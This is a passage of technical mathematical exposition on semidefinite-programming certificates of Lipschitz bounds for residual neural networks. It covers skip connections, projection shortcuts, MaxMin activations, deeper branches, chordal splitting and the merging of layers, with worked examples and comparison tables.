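The two terms in the large brackets have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $t=|a+2|/|a|$. The minimum of the whole fraction is $\tfrac12\big(|a(a+2)|+a(a+2)\big)$. This is $a^2+2a$ when that number is positive and zero otherwise. Adding the 1 gives $\rho=\max\big(1,(1+a)^2\big)$, so

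$$L=\max(1,|1+a|).$$

(At $a=-2$ the formula gives $t=0$, and the original inequality holds there with $\rho=1$. If $w_1=0$ and $w_2\ne0$, no finite multiplier reaches $\rho=1$, but large ones come as close as anyone likes.)

The result is exact for a ReLU. The hidden neuron responds with some slope $s$ between 0 and 1, so the output changes by $(1+as)\Delta u$, and $|1+as|$ is largest at $s=0$ or $s=1$. A ReLU attains both slopes. The result is also exact for tanh, whose slope is 1 at the origin and approaches 0 far from it. It is loose for the sigmoid whenever $a>0$, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds $1/4$.

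The elementary bound is $1+|a|$. With $w_2=1$, the numbers compare as follows:

| Branch gain $a$ | Best $\lambda$ | Bound from Lemma 12 | Elementary bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| −3 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |

In a chain of such blocks, each junction number is the next one times $\max(1,(1+a)^2)$. For ten blocks with $a=-1$, Lemma 12 therefore certifies a bound of 1, compared with 1024 from the elementary estimate. For ten blocks with $a=1$, both methods give 1024, and with ReLUs and no biases the blocks do multiply positive inputs by 1024.

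The ratio between the two bounds is largest at $a=-2$, where the ReLU block is $u-2\phi(u)=-|u|$. A composition of ten such blocks has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its elementary bound is $3^{10}=59{,}049$.

### Branches at an angle

With more than one input, a branch can do something between reinforcing and cancelling. Suppose the block has two inputs, its hidden neuron reads the first, and the branch subtracts the result from the second:

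$$y_1=u_1,\qquad y_2=u_2-\phi(u_1).$$

Here $W_1^\top\Lambda$ has only a first entry, $\lambda$, and $XW_2$ with $X=I$ has only a second entry, $-1$. They neither add nor cancel, and the condition is

$$\rho\ge1+\frac{\lambda^2+1}{2\lambda-1}.$$

The minimum is at $\lambda^2=\lambda+1$, so the best multiplier is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The certified bound $L$ has the same value. It is again exact, because when the neuron is on, the block is the matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, whose spectral norm is the golden ratio. The elementary bound is 2.

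For ReLU blocks with a single hidden neuron, minimising $\rho$ with $X=I$ gives the true constant, however many inputs there are. The quadratic constraint for one neuron allows exactly the changes $\Delta r=s\,\Delta z$ with $s$ in $[0,1]$, where $\Delta z$ is the change in the neuron's input, and a ReLU can produce all of them. The S-procedure is also exact when there is only one quadratic constraint, by the S-lemma.

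A cheaper method recovers part of this gain without a semidefinite solver. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the loop transformation, which splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller Lipschitz constant. If $\phi$ has slopes between 0 and 1, then $\phi(z)-z/2$ has slopes between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. Moving the linear part $z/2$ over to the skip connection and only then applying the triangle inequality gives, for a residual block,

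$$L\le\big\|I+\tfrac12W_2W_1\big\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

In the scalar case this is $|1+a/2|+|a|/2 = \max(1,|1+a|)$. The elementary estimate is therefore loose in that case because it allows the activation to have slope $-1$, not because it uses the triangle inequality. With several inputs the loop transformation does lose some tightness, because it takes the norms of the two parts separately. In the golden-ratio example it gives 1.78, between Lemma 12's 1.62 and the elementary 2.

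### Projection shortcuts

A plain skip connection works only if the input and the output of the branch have the same size. Where a network changes the size of its signal, a projection shortcut applies a linear map $H$ to the skipped signal before the addition:

$$y=Hu+G\,\phi(Wu+b).$$

The derivation is unchanged except that $\Delta y=H\Delta u+G\Delta r$, and the result is

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_--H^\top XH&-W^\top\Lambda-H^\top XG\\-\Lambda W-G^\top XH&2\Lambda-G^\top XG\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

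Araujo and colleagues stated their theorem in this form, apart from the junction matrices. Setting $H=I$ recovers Lemma 12, while setting $H=0$ removes the shortcut and leaves the LipSDP inequality for one hidden layer. The cross term is $H^\top XG$, so it matters whether the branch's output agrees with the projected signal $Hu$ rather than with $u$.

For single numbers $h$, $g$ and $w$, the same minimisation as before gives the certified bound $\max(|h|,|h+gw|)$, which is exact for a ReLU. The elementary bound is $|h|+|gw|$, or $\|H\|+\|G\|\,\|W\|$ for matrices. The certified bound can fall below 1 if the shortcut shrinks its input. For example, when $h=0.5$ and $gw=-0.8$, the certified bound is 0.5 and the elementary bound is 1.3.

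### An activation after the addition

The original ResNet has another ReLU after the addition, so a block with one hidden layer in its branch outputs

$$v=\phi(u+W_2r+b_2).$$

The outer activation needs its own multiplier. Let $\Lambda_1$ belong to the hidden layer and $\Lambda_2$ to the outer activation, whose input changes by $\Delta u+W_2\Delta r$. Subtracting both quadratic constraints and collecting terms in the order $\Delta u,\Delta r,\Delta v$ gives

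$$\begin{bmatrix}X_-&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&-\Lambda_2\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&-W_2^\top\Lambda_2\\-\Lambda_2&-\Lambda_2W_2&2\Lambda_2-X\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

This matrix looks like the LipSDP matrix for two hidden layers, except that the LipSDP matrix has zeros in the corners instead of $-\Lambda_2$. The $-\Lambda_2$ terms come from the skip connection, which links the residual block's input directly to the outer activation.

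One can also leave Lemma 12 as it is and treat the outer ReLU as a further layer with the identity as its weight matrix. The junction matrix between the addition and the ReLU then has to be at least

$$X+(X-\Lambda_2)(2\Lambda_2-X)^{-1}(X-\Lambda_2),$$

by the formula from the previous section. If $X$ is diagonal, $\Lambda_2=X$ removes the second term and the outer activation costs nothing. Otherwise the outer activation generally raises the requirement on the block before it.

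In the scalar case the certified bound therefore stays at $\max(1,|1+a|)$, but it may no longer equal the true constant. With $a=-1$ and no biases, the block computes $\phi(\min(u,0))$, which is zero for every input, yet the certified bound is still 1. This gap arises because the inequality contains no biases, not because of the relaxation. Any bound it certifies must hold for all biases. With $b_2=1$, the same weights give $\phi(\min(u,0)+1)$, which has slope 1 between $-1$ and 0, so no method that ignores biases can certify a bound below 1 for these weights.

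### Where exactness fails

The same thing can happen without an outer activation once the branch has two hidden neurons. The block

$$y=u-\phi(u)+\phi(-u)$$

outputs zero for every input, yet the smallest bound that Lemma 12 can certify is 1. Setting $\Delta r=0$ shows why it cannot be smaller: the top-left block then requires $X_-\succeq X$. A block with a plain skip connection can never reduce the junction matrix, because the quadratic constraints always allow for the possibility that the whole branch is off. In this example the branch is never off, but the constraints miss the link between its two ReLUs, as they did for $\phi(x)-\phi(-x)$.

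A more practical case is MaxMin, the version of GroupSort that sorts neurons in pairs. It is popular in networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants because it preserves the length of gradients. MaxMin is not slope-restricted entry by entry, since each output depends on two inputs. Araujo and colleagues exclude GroupSort from their results on residual layers for this reason. But there seems to be an easy way around the problem, because ReLUs with a projection shortcut can compute MaxMin:

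$$\max(u_1,u_2)=u_2+\phi(u_1-u_2),\qquad\min(u_1,u_2)=u_2-\phi(u_2-u_1).$$

In the notation above,

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Sorting two numbers never increases the distance between two pairs, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. But *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* shows that the smallest $\rho$ the inequality allows for this block is 2, which certifies only $L=\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

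It is easy to check this by hand. With $\Delta r=0$ and a change only in $u_2$, both outputs change by $\Delta u_2$, so the inequality requires $\rho\ge2$. For $\rho=2$ and $\Lambda=I$ the quadratic form is

$$(\Delta u_1-\Delta r_1)^2+(\Delta u_1+\Delta r_2)^2,$$

which is never negative. The elementary bound, $\|H\|+\|G\|\,\|W\|=\sqrt2+2\approx3.41$, is much worse, but that is little comfort when the right answer is 1.

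Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the slopes of the two ReLUs between a given pair of inputs. Since $\phi(z)-\phi(-z)=z$, these slopes add up to 1. The maximum changes by $s_1\Delta u_1+s_2\Delta u_2$ and the minimum by $s_2\Delta u_1+s_1\Delta u_2$. These are weighted averages with the weights swapped, so the output change is no longer than the input change. The inequality also allows $s_1=s_2=0$, where the output is $(u_2,u_2)$ and a change in $u_2$ alone grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

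Biases can produce this case. With a bias of $-1$ on both ReLUs, both are off whenever $u_1$ and $u_2$ differ by less than 1, and the block's Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2$. The inequality gives a bound that holds for every choice of biases, so $\sqrt2$ is the best possible bound of this kind for these weights. More elaborate constraints on changes in the ReLU, such as the complete set that Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues characterise, cannot tighten it, because they also hold for every choice of biases.

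### Constraints made for MaxMin

The repair is to stop rewriting MaxMin as ReLUs and describe it directly. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* uses two facts. Sorting a pair does not increase distances, and it does not change the sum of the pair. If $\Delta z$ and $\Delta v$ are the changes in a pair before and after sorting, then

$$\Delta z^\top T\Delta z\ge\Delta v^\top T\Delta v,\qquad T=\lambda I+\gamma\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

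for any $\lambda\ge0$ and any $\gamma$, positive or negative. The $\lambda$ part expresses the distance property. The $\gamma$ part contributes equally to both sides, because the sums change by the same amount, so its sign is free. For MaxMin on its own, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0$ certify the correct bound of 1 immediately. Each pair has two unknowns, the same number that LipSDP would use for two ReLUs.

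The second unknown is useful when later layers depend on the sum. For example, a network that sorts the pair $(x,-x)$ and adds the two results always outputs zero. With $\gamma=0$, the best certified bound is still 2, the product of the spectral norms. With $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the inequality holds for every positive $\rho$, so the certified bound can be made arbitrarily small.

On trained networks the choice of description matters more as depth grows. The same paper compared the methods on MaxMin classifiers for MNIST, using the largest gradient over 200,000 random inputs as a lower bound on the true constant. For the eight-layer network with 64 neurons per layer, the results were:

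| Method | Value | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 258 | – |
| Constraints made for MaxMin | 722 | 116 s |
| Product of spectral norms | 1,241 | – |
| MaxMin rewritten as residual ReLUs | 1,684 | 1,426 s |

The rewritten version took more than twelve times as long as the direct one and still gave a looser bound than the product bound. The product bound can use MaxMin's Lipschitz constant of 1, while the rewritten version can lose a factor of up to $\sqrt2$ at every activation layer. The two-layer network with 128 neurons had few layers over which this loss could accumulate, and the rewritten version gave 72.2, better than the product bound's 80.0 and close to the 70.9 from the direct constraints.

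The constraints for MaxMin also work inside residual blocks, where they replace the slope constraint in the derivation of Lemma 12. On a five-layer residual MNIST classifier with 32 neurons per layer, they gave a bound of 29.8, compared with 55.6 from the elementary estimate and a sampled lower bound of 15.3. With eight layers and 128 neurons per layer, the corresponding values were 17.7, 34.9 and 7.8. In both cases, the program's bound was about half the elementary estimate and about twice the sampled lower bound.

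Those experiments used one large inequality for all the residual blocks. When it is written in terms of the hidden signals, each block's input depends on every earlier branch, so the matrix is dense. The eight-layer network took 4,629 seconds. For slope-restricted activations, Lemma 12 avoids the dense matrix by passing the sum $y$ between blocks, so each inequality involves only one branch.

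## A skip connection over several layers

Many residual branches have more than one hidden layer, a case Lemma 12 does not cover. In ResNet-50, for example, each branch is a stack of three convolutions with two hidden signals between them. Pauli and colleagues remark that longer branches have similar inequalities but omit them for lack of space. The derivation is short, and the result looks like a small change to the LipSDP matrix. However, splitting the inequality into one piece per layer is no longer computationally easy, and the inequality cannot certify a bound of 1 for a block with a plain skip connection unless the branch does nothing.

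### The inequality

Let the branch have $n$ hidden layers:

$$r_0=u,\qquad r_k=\phi(W_kr_{k-1}+b_k)\ \ (k=1,\dots,n),\qquad y=u+W_{n+1}r_n+b_{n+1}.$$

Only the last hidden signal reaches the addition, so $\Delta y=\Delta u+W_{n+1}\Delta r_n$. Subtracting one quadratic constraint per hidden layer gives the requirement

$$\Delta u^\top X_-\Delta u-\Delta y^\top X\Delta y-\sum_{k=1}^n2\,\Delta r_k^\top\Lambda_k(W_k\Delta r_{k-1}-\Delta r_k)\ge0$$

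for all $\Delta u,\Delta r_1,\dots,\Delta r_n$. The expansion of $\Delta y^\top X\Delta y$ is the same as for one hidden layer, except that its cross term now links $\Delta u$ to $\Delta r_n$. For $n\ge2$, collecting terms gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_--X&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&&&-XW_{n+1}\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&-W_2^\top\Lambda_2&&\\&-\Lambda_2W_2&\ddots&\ddots&\\&&\ddots&2\Lambda_{n-1}&-W_n^\top\Lambda_n\\-W_{n+1}^\top X&&&-\Lambda_nW_n&2\Lambda_n-W_{n+1}^\top XW_{n+1}\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

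where empty positions are zero. Without the corner blocks the matrix would be block tridiagonal, like LipSDP's. With $n=1$, the corner block lands on top of $-W_1^\top\Lambda_1$ and the sum is the off-diagonal block of Lemma 12. With $n=2$, the corners fill the only zeros that the matrix had. From $n=3$ onwards some zeros remain.

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, derived the same matrix with the opposite sign, for the case $X_-=L^2I$ and $X=I$. They called it pseudo-tri-diagonal, while the later *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* uses the more descriptive "cyclic tridiagonal". Both papers print the constraints on the activations with the inequality sign reversed, but the final matrix is correct. Both also allow a projection shortcut, which enters the top-left and corner blocks just as it does for one hidden layer. They aim to build networks that satisfy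 the inequality, and the corner blocks make that harder too. Juston and colleagues found the eigenvalues too complex to work with directly, and the later paper factorises the matrix instead.

### Why the branch cannot be cut like a chain

GLipSDP can cut a feedforward network between any two layers without loosening the bound. A graph of the matrix helps explain why a residual branch is different. The graph has one point for each signal, and a line joins two points if the matrix has a nonzero block linking their signals. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. A chord is a line between two points of a cycle that are not neighbours on it, and a graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has a chord.

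A graph is chordal if and only if every positive semidefinite matrix with its pattern of zeros is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each confined to one maximal clique (a clique not contained in a larger one). Kočvara (2019) states the theorem in this form in *Decomposition of arrow type positive semidefinite matrices with application to topology optimization*; several mathematicians had proved the theorem independently in the 1980s. The matrices in the sum can vary only where cliques overlap, so the extra unknowns go there.

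The graph of a feedforward network is a chain. It has no cycles, so it is chordal, and its maximal cliques are the pairs of neighbouring signals. Two consecutive pairs share one signal, and the extra unknowns on that signal form the junction matrix. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues used this argument to split LipSDP and proved that the split does not change the optimal value.

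Xue and colleagues report that their estimate improves by at least an order of magnitude as the program's setting $\tau$ grows, but only the values at $\tau=0$ are certified bounds. For $\tau\ge1$, the program includes the pairwise multipliers that made LipSDP-Network wrong. The splitting theorem is unaffected because it concerns only the pattern of zeros.

In a residual block, the corner connects $r_n$ to $u$ and closes the chain into a cycle, $u\to r_1\to\dots\to r_n\to u$. With two hidden layers, the cycle is a triangle, which is a single clique and can't be split into smaller ones. With three hidden layers, it is a cycle of four points without a chord, so the theorem no longer guarantees a split.

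Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, show the standard fix on this same graph. Adding one chord produces two triangles that share it. If the chord joins $u$ and $r_2$, one inequality covers $(u,r_1,r_2)$ and another covers $(u,r_2,r_3)$. The junction matrix between them must then act on the pair $(u,r_2)$.

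Treating layers as time steps leads to the same conclusion, because the state has to contain everything that the remaining layers use. Halfway through a residual branch, the state is the pair $(r_2, u)$, since the addition at the end uses $u$. A quadratic value function of this pair needs a matrix with twice as many rows as one of $r_2$ alone.

Cutting the block adds many unknowns. If every signal has 64 entries, a junction matrix for one signal has $64\cdot65/2=2{,}080$ free entries, while one for a pair has $128\cdot129/2=8{,}256$. With three hidden layers, the cut adds 8,256 unknowns but only replaces one inequality of 256 rows with two of 192 rows each. Apart from the junction matrices at the ends of the block, the uncut version has just 192 multipliers.

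Longer branches gain more from cutting. A branch with ten hidden layers has a 704-row inequality, which splits into nine inequalities with 192 rows each. But the split requires eight pair matrices, with 66,048 entries in total. A feedforward chain over the same signals splits into ten inequalities with 128 rows each, and its junction matrices have 18,720 entries in total.

The chords can be placed in more than one way. In the four-point cycle, a chord between $r_1$ and $r_3$ works just as well, and it takes less computation if the hidden layers are narrower than the skipped input. This chord still needs a pair matrix, but on two hidden signals.

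Kočvara shows how to shrink such matrices when the large matrix has an arrow shape, with a band along the diagonal and a few full rows and columns at the edge. In the paper's application to the design of load-bearing structures, the edge is a single column and each extra matrix reduces to a vector. The residual inequality also has this shape, with $u$ as the edge. But Kočvara's theorem assumes the edge is narrower than the overlaps in the band, and here both are 64 wide.

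### What the cross block is worth

It is tempting to save unknowns by giving $u$ and the hidden signal separate junction matrices, which means setting the cross block of the pair matrix to zero. A block with one hidden neuron shows the cost. It does not need cutting, but nothing prevents a cut just before the addition. With one input, weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, gain $a=w_1w_2$ and $X=1$, the two conditions are

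$$\rho\,\Delta u^2-2\lambda\Delta r(w_1\Delta u-\Delta r)\ \ge\ p\,\Delta u^2+2c\,\Delta u\Delta r+q\,\Delta r^2\ \ge\ (\Delta u+w_2\Delta r)^2.$$

The middle expression is the one for the pair matrix, whose cross entry is $c$. Choosing $p=1$, $c=w_2$ and $q=w_2^2$ makes the right-hand inequality an equality and recovers Lemma 12.

Now set $c=0$. The right-hand inequality becomes $(p-1)(q-w_2^2)\ge w_2^2$. Writing $p=1+t$, the smallest allowed $q$ is $w_2^2(1+1/t)$. In the left-hand inequality the best multiplier is $\lambda=q$, which gives $\rho=p+w_1^2q$, and so

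$$\rho=1+t+a^2\Big(1+\frac1t\Big).$$

The minimum is at $t=|a|$, where $\rho=(1+|a|)^2$, so the certified bound equals the elementary bound, $1+|a|$. For $a=-1$ this is 2, whereas the full pair matrix certifies 1. Lemma 12's entire improvement in this case comes from the single number $c$, which records whether the branch reinforces or opposes the skip connection.

With several inputs, the loss can be smaller. In the earlier example with $y_1=u_1$ and $y_2=u_2-\phi(u_1)$, the branch takes the first coordinate as input and changes only the second. Separate matrices for $u$ and $r$ still certify the golden ratio, with $p_1=1$ and $p_2\approx2.618$ on the diagonal of the matrix for $u$ and $q\approx1.618$ for $r$. The cross block doesn't improve this bound because the sign of the branch makes no difference in this network.

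### Two ReLUs in a row

Even without any cut, the inequality for a deeper branch is looser than Lemma 12. The smallest example is

$$y=u-\phi(\phi(u)).$$

For a ReLU, $\phi(\phi(u))=\phi(u)$, so this is again $\min(u,0)$, with Lipschitz constant 1. The elementary bound is 2. With $X=1$ and $X_-=\rho$, the inequality is

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho-1&-\lambda_1&1\\-\lambda_1&2\lambda_1&-\lambda_2\\1&-\lambda_2&2\lambda_2-1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

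At $\rho=4/3$, $\lambda_1=2/3$ and $\lambda_2=2$ the matrix has rank one, and its quadratic form is

$$\tfrac13(\Delta u-2\Delta r_1+3\Delta r_2)^2.$$

This is never negative, so the certified bound is $L=2/\sqrt3\approx1.155$.

No other multipliers do better, for a geometric reason. If a quadratic form is nonnegative for all numbers $\Delta u,\Delta r_1,\Delta r_2$, then it is also nonnegative when these are vectors in the plane and inner products replace products, because the new form is the sum of the original form over the two coordinates. The quadratic constraint on the first activation becomes $\Delta r_1\cdot(\Delta u-\Delta r_1)\ge0$, which puts the tip of $\Delta r_1$ inside or on the circle that has $\Delta u$ as its diameter. So $\Delta r_1$ may turn away from $\Delta u$ by up to 90 degrees, provided that its length is at most the length of $\Delta u$ times the cosine of the angle.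 $\Delta r_2$ may turn away from $\Delta r_1$ in the same way.

Take

$$\Delta u=(1,0),\qquad\Delta r_1=\Big(\frac13,\frac{\sqrt2}3\Big),\qquad\Delta r_2=\Big(-\frac19,\frac{2\sqrt2}9\Big).$$

Both constraints hold with equality, and $\|\Delta u-\Delta r_2\|^2=4/3$. The multiplier terms vanish for these vectors, so every valid $\rho$ must be at least $4/3$. Each activation turns the signal by about 54.7 degrees. After two activations the signal is about 109 degrees from $\Delta u$, so subtracting it from $\Delta u$ gives a vector longer than $\Delta u$. After one activation the signal is never more than 90 degrees from $\Delta u$, which is why Lemma 12 can certify a bound of 1.

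A network with one input obviously cannot turn anything by 54.7 degrees. A network with two inputs can. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the unit vectors in the directions of $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$ above, and consider the block

$$y=u-c_2\,\phi\Big(\tfrac1{\sqrt3}\,\phi(c_1^\top u)\Big),$$

which has one ReLU in each hidden layer. A change of $(1,0)$ while both ReLUs are on changes the output by about $(1.111,-0.314)$, whose length is $2/\sqrt3$. The same multipliers, $2/3$ and 2, certify this network, and here the bound is exact. The inequality is loose for the one-input network because its terms are also compatible with behaviour like this.

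The same geometry gives the bound for other gains. For $y=u+a\,\phi(\phi(u))$ with $a$ between $-3$ and 0, the smallest certified value is $\rho=4/(4-|a|)$. For $a<0$, the multipliers $\lambda_1=2(\rho-1)$ and $\lambda_2=2|a|$ attain it. With a ReLU, the numbers compare as follows:

| Gain $a$ | True constant | Certified bound | Elementary bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.069 | 1.5 |
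| −1 | 1 | 1.155 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 | 1.414 | 3 |
| −3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

For small negative gains, the certified bound exceeds 1 by about $|a|/8$, compared with $|a|$ for the elementary bound. The inequality is therefore much tighter than the elementary estimate for weak branches, though it is not exact.

The certified bound gets looser with depth, although the true constant is always 1. For three ReLUs in a row, $y=u-\phi(\phi(\phi(u)))$, the bound is $9/7\approx1.286$, with multipliers $36/49$, $9/7$ and $9/4$. For ten it is about 1.65. As the number of ReLUs grows, it approaches the elementary bound of 2, because many small turns can reverse a signal while hardly shortening it. For example, a hundred turns of 1.8 degrees add up to 180 degrees and leave 95% of the length.

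The case with three ReLUs is also the first with a four-point cycle, so it can test the way of cutting that needs less computation. The two smaller inequalities still certify $9/7$ with a full pair matrix on $(u,r_2)$, but the bound rises back to 2 with separate numbers for $u$ and $r_2$. This is because the second inequality then doesn't restrict the direction of $r_2$, so it allows $\Delta r_2=-\Delta u$.

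The looseness also compounds over a stack of blocks. Ten copies of $y=u-\phi(\phi(u))$ in a row have Lipschitz constant 1, but the certified bound is $(4/3)^5\approx4.2$. This is much tighter than the elementary bound of 1024, and merging the ten blocks into one inequality would leave the certified bound unchanged.

An easy fix for this network is to delete the second ReLU, which is redundant. More generally, if the signal passes from one activation to the next with weight 1, their composition has slopes between 0 and 1, and adding this as a quadratic constraint brings the bound back to 1. But a general weight matrix $W_2$ mixes the neurons, so no such constraint is available.

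### No certificate of 1 for deeper branches

The certified bound is above 1 in all these examples with a negative gain, even when the branch is very weak. The bound is above 1 for every block with a plain skip connection and two or more hidden layers, unless its branch is constant.

Suppose that the inequality holds with $X_-=X$, so that the block does not increase the value function at all. The top-left block of the matrix is then zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal must have zeros in the whole of that row, since the matrix with rows $(0,b)$ and $(b,c)$ has determinant $-b^2$. So every other block in the top row has to vanish:

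$$W_1^\top\Lambda_1=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad XW_{n+1}=0.$$

GLipSDP requires positive multipliers, so $W_1=0$. The first hidden layer then ignores its input, and the branch only adds a constant. (If $X$ is positive definite, $W_{n+1}$ has to be zero as well.)

With one hidden layer, the two terms share a block, so the condition is $W_1^\top\Lambda+XW_2=0$. A branch that opposes the skip connection can satisfy this, which is why the bound for $u-\phi(u)$ is 1. In a deeper branch, the terms are in different blocks and cannot cancel.

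This result extends to a stack of such blocks. Each block requires $X_-\succeq X$, so the junction matrices cannot increase from input to output. For a certified bound of 1, the stack starts and ends with $X=I$, so every junction matrix in between must also equal $I$, and every branch with two or more hidden layers must be constant.

A ReLU after the addition doesn't help. If all the hidden changes are zero and the change after the outer ReLU equals $\Delta u$, the quadratic form is $\Delta u^\top(X_--X)\Delta u=0$. A positive semidefinite matrix maps any vector whose quadratic form is zero to zero, so the row for the first hidden layer again gives $W_1=0$.

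Shrinking the skipped signal does help. For a skip matrix $A$ and a target bound $L$, the construction in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* starts from the block $L^2I-A^\top A$, which has to be positive semidefinite, and then inverts it. For $A=I$ and $L=1$ that block is zero and can't be inverted, so the paper's formula for $A$ keeps the norm of $A$ strictly below $L$. For $y=0.9u-g\,\phi(\phi(u))$, the inequality certifies a bound of 1 for every $g$ from 0 up to 0.684, whereas the elementary bound allows $g$ only up to 0.1.

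The argument also assumes that the activations' slope can reach zero. If it never falls below some $m>0$, as with a leaky ReLU, the quadratic constraint adds a positive term to the top-left block. In the example with two activations in a row, a weak opposing branch can get a bound of 1 once $m$ exceeds $3-2\sqrt2\approx0.17$. Below that, two turns can still add up to more than 90 degrees, so the common leaky ReLU slope of 0.01 is too small to help.

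A more thorough remedy is to change the wiring. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, use a feed-through network as the branch, in which every hidden layer reads the block's input directly and also writes directly to its output:

$$r_k=\phi(W_kr_{k-1}+U_ku+b_k),\qquad y=\mu u+\sum_kY_kr_k+b_y.$$

(There is no $W_1$ term because the first layer takes only $u$ as input.) The goal is to certify both a Lipschitz bound $\nu$ and strong monotonicity, $\Delta y\cdot\Delta u\ge\mu\|\Delta u\|^2$. The quadratic form for monotonicity has a zero block for $\Delta u$, so by the same argument the cross blocks must vanish, which gives $Y_k=U_k^\top\Lambda_k$ for every layer. An ordinary branch with two or more hidden layers has only $U_1$ and its last $Y_k$, and the condition forces both to be zero. In a feed-through network, each layer has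 both a $U_k$ and a $Y_k$, so the condition can hold with nonzero weights.

Wang and colleagues add one more matrix inequality, which limits the size of the branch through the number $\gamma=\nu-\mu$. Summing the activation constraints then shows that the change $h$ in the branch's output satisfies

$$h\cdot\Delta u\ \ge\ \frac1\gamma\|h\|^2.$$

This is the circle condition applied to the whole branch. The change in the branch's output stays within 90 degrees of the change in its input, however many layers it has. If $\gamma\le2$, subtracting the branch from a plain skip connection gives $\|\Delta u-h\|\le\|\Delta u\|$, a Lipschitz bound of 1 at any depth.

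## Merging layers removes variables without loosening the bound

The inequality for a residual branch contains no junction matrices. Ordinary layers can each have their own inequality, or one larger inequality can replace several and eliminate the junction matrices between them. In the earlier MNIST network, merging all the layers removes five junction matrices, which account for 25,250 of the 25,751 unknowns. This doesn't loosen the bound, provided that the junction matrices could be any symmetric matrices, although having fewer unknowns often does, as with the tied multipliers of LipSDP-Layer.

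### The merged inequality

Take $m$ consecutive layers, each a linear map followed by an activation, with junction matrix $X_-$ before the first and $X$ after the last. In Lemma 14 of the GLipSDP paper, Pauli and colleagues certify the whole group with

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_-&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&&\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&\ddots&\\&\ddots&\ddots&-W_m^\top\Lambda_m\\&&-\Lambda_mW_m&2\Lambda_m-X\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

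where empty positions are zero. For $m=1$ this is the usual inequality for one layer. If the group contains every layer with an activation, $X_-=\rho I$ and $X$ is the final weight matrix's $W^\top W$, it is LipSDP. There are many groupings in between. Merging the six layers of the MNIST network in pairs, for example, gives inequalities with 984, 300 and 200 rows and keeps two of the five junction matrices.

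One direction of the comparison needs only addition. Write

$$s_k=2\,\Delta v_k^\top\Lambda_k(W_k\Delta v_{k-1}-\Delta v_k)$$

for the quadratic constraint of layer $k$. The separate inequalities for two layers say that both brackets below are nonnegative, and their sum is

$$\begin{aligned}&\big(\Delta v_0^\top X_0\Delta v_0-\Delta v_1^\top X_1\Delta v_1-s_1\big)+\big(\Delta v_1^\top X_1\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2^\top X_2\Delta v_2-s_2\big)\\&\qquad=\Delta v_0^\top X_0\Delta v_0-\Delta v_2^\top X_2\Delta v_2-s_1-s_2.\end{aligned}$$

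The junction matrix $X_1$ cancels, and the right-hand side is the quadratic form of the merged inequality. So if we delete $X_1$ from any solution of the separate inequalities, the same $\rho$ and multipliers satisfy the merged one, which means that merging cannot give a worse bound.

### Recovering the junction matrices

Merging cannot give a better bound. The merged inequality only requires the sum of the two brackets to be nonnegative, but Theorem 1 of the GLipSDP paper shows that whenever it holds, some choice of $X_1$ makes both brackets nonnegative.

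The theorem covers the more general supplies from the 2022 dissipativity paper. Let $s_k$ now be any quadratic expression in the changes before and after layer $k$, and suppose that

$$\rho\,\|\Delta v_0\|^2-\|\Delta v_l\|^2\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^l s_k(\Delta v_{k-1},\Delta v_k)$$

for all vectors. Then there are matrices $X_0=\rho I,\,X_1,\dots,X_l=I$ such that

$$s_k(\Delta u,\Delta v)\ \le\ \Delta u^\top X_{k-1}\Delta u-\Delta v^\top X_k\Delta v$$

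for every layer $k$ and all $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$. When $s_k$ is the activation's quadratic constraint, the second statement is the GLipSDP inequality for layer $k$. The final linear layer fits the same pattern with $\Lambda_l=I$, because its inequality then reduces to $X_{l-1}\succeq W_l^\top W_l$.

(The paper prints several signs around the theorem the wrong way round. As printed, the large inequality requires $R_1\preceq-\rho I$ while the condition on the first layer requires $R_1\succeq0$, so no network could satisfy both. The proof works once the signs are corrected.)

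The proof is an induction that removes one layer at a time from the output end. In a merged inequality for $m$ layers, the terms that contain the last signal are

$$\Delta v_m^\top(2\Lambda_m-X_m)\Delta v_m-2\,\Delta v_m^\top\Lambda_mW_m\Delta v_{m-1}.$$

If $2\Lambda_m-X_m$ is positive definite, completing the square shows that their minimum over $\Delta v_m$ is $-\Delta v_{m-1}^\top X_{m-1}\Delta v_{m-1}$, with

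$$X_{m-1}=W_m^\top\Lambda_m(2\Lambda_m-X_m)^{-1}\Lambda_mW_m.$$

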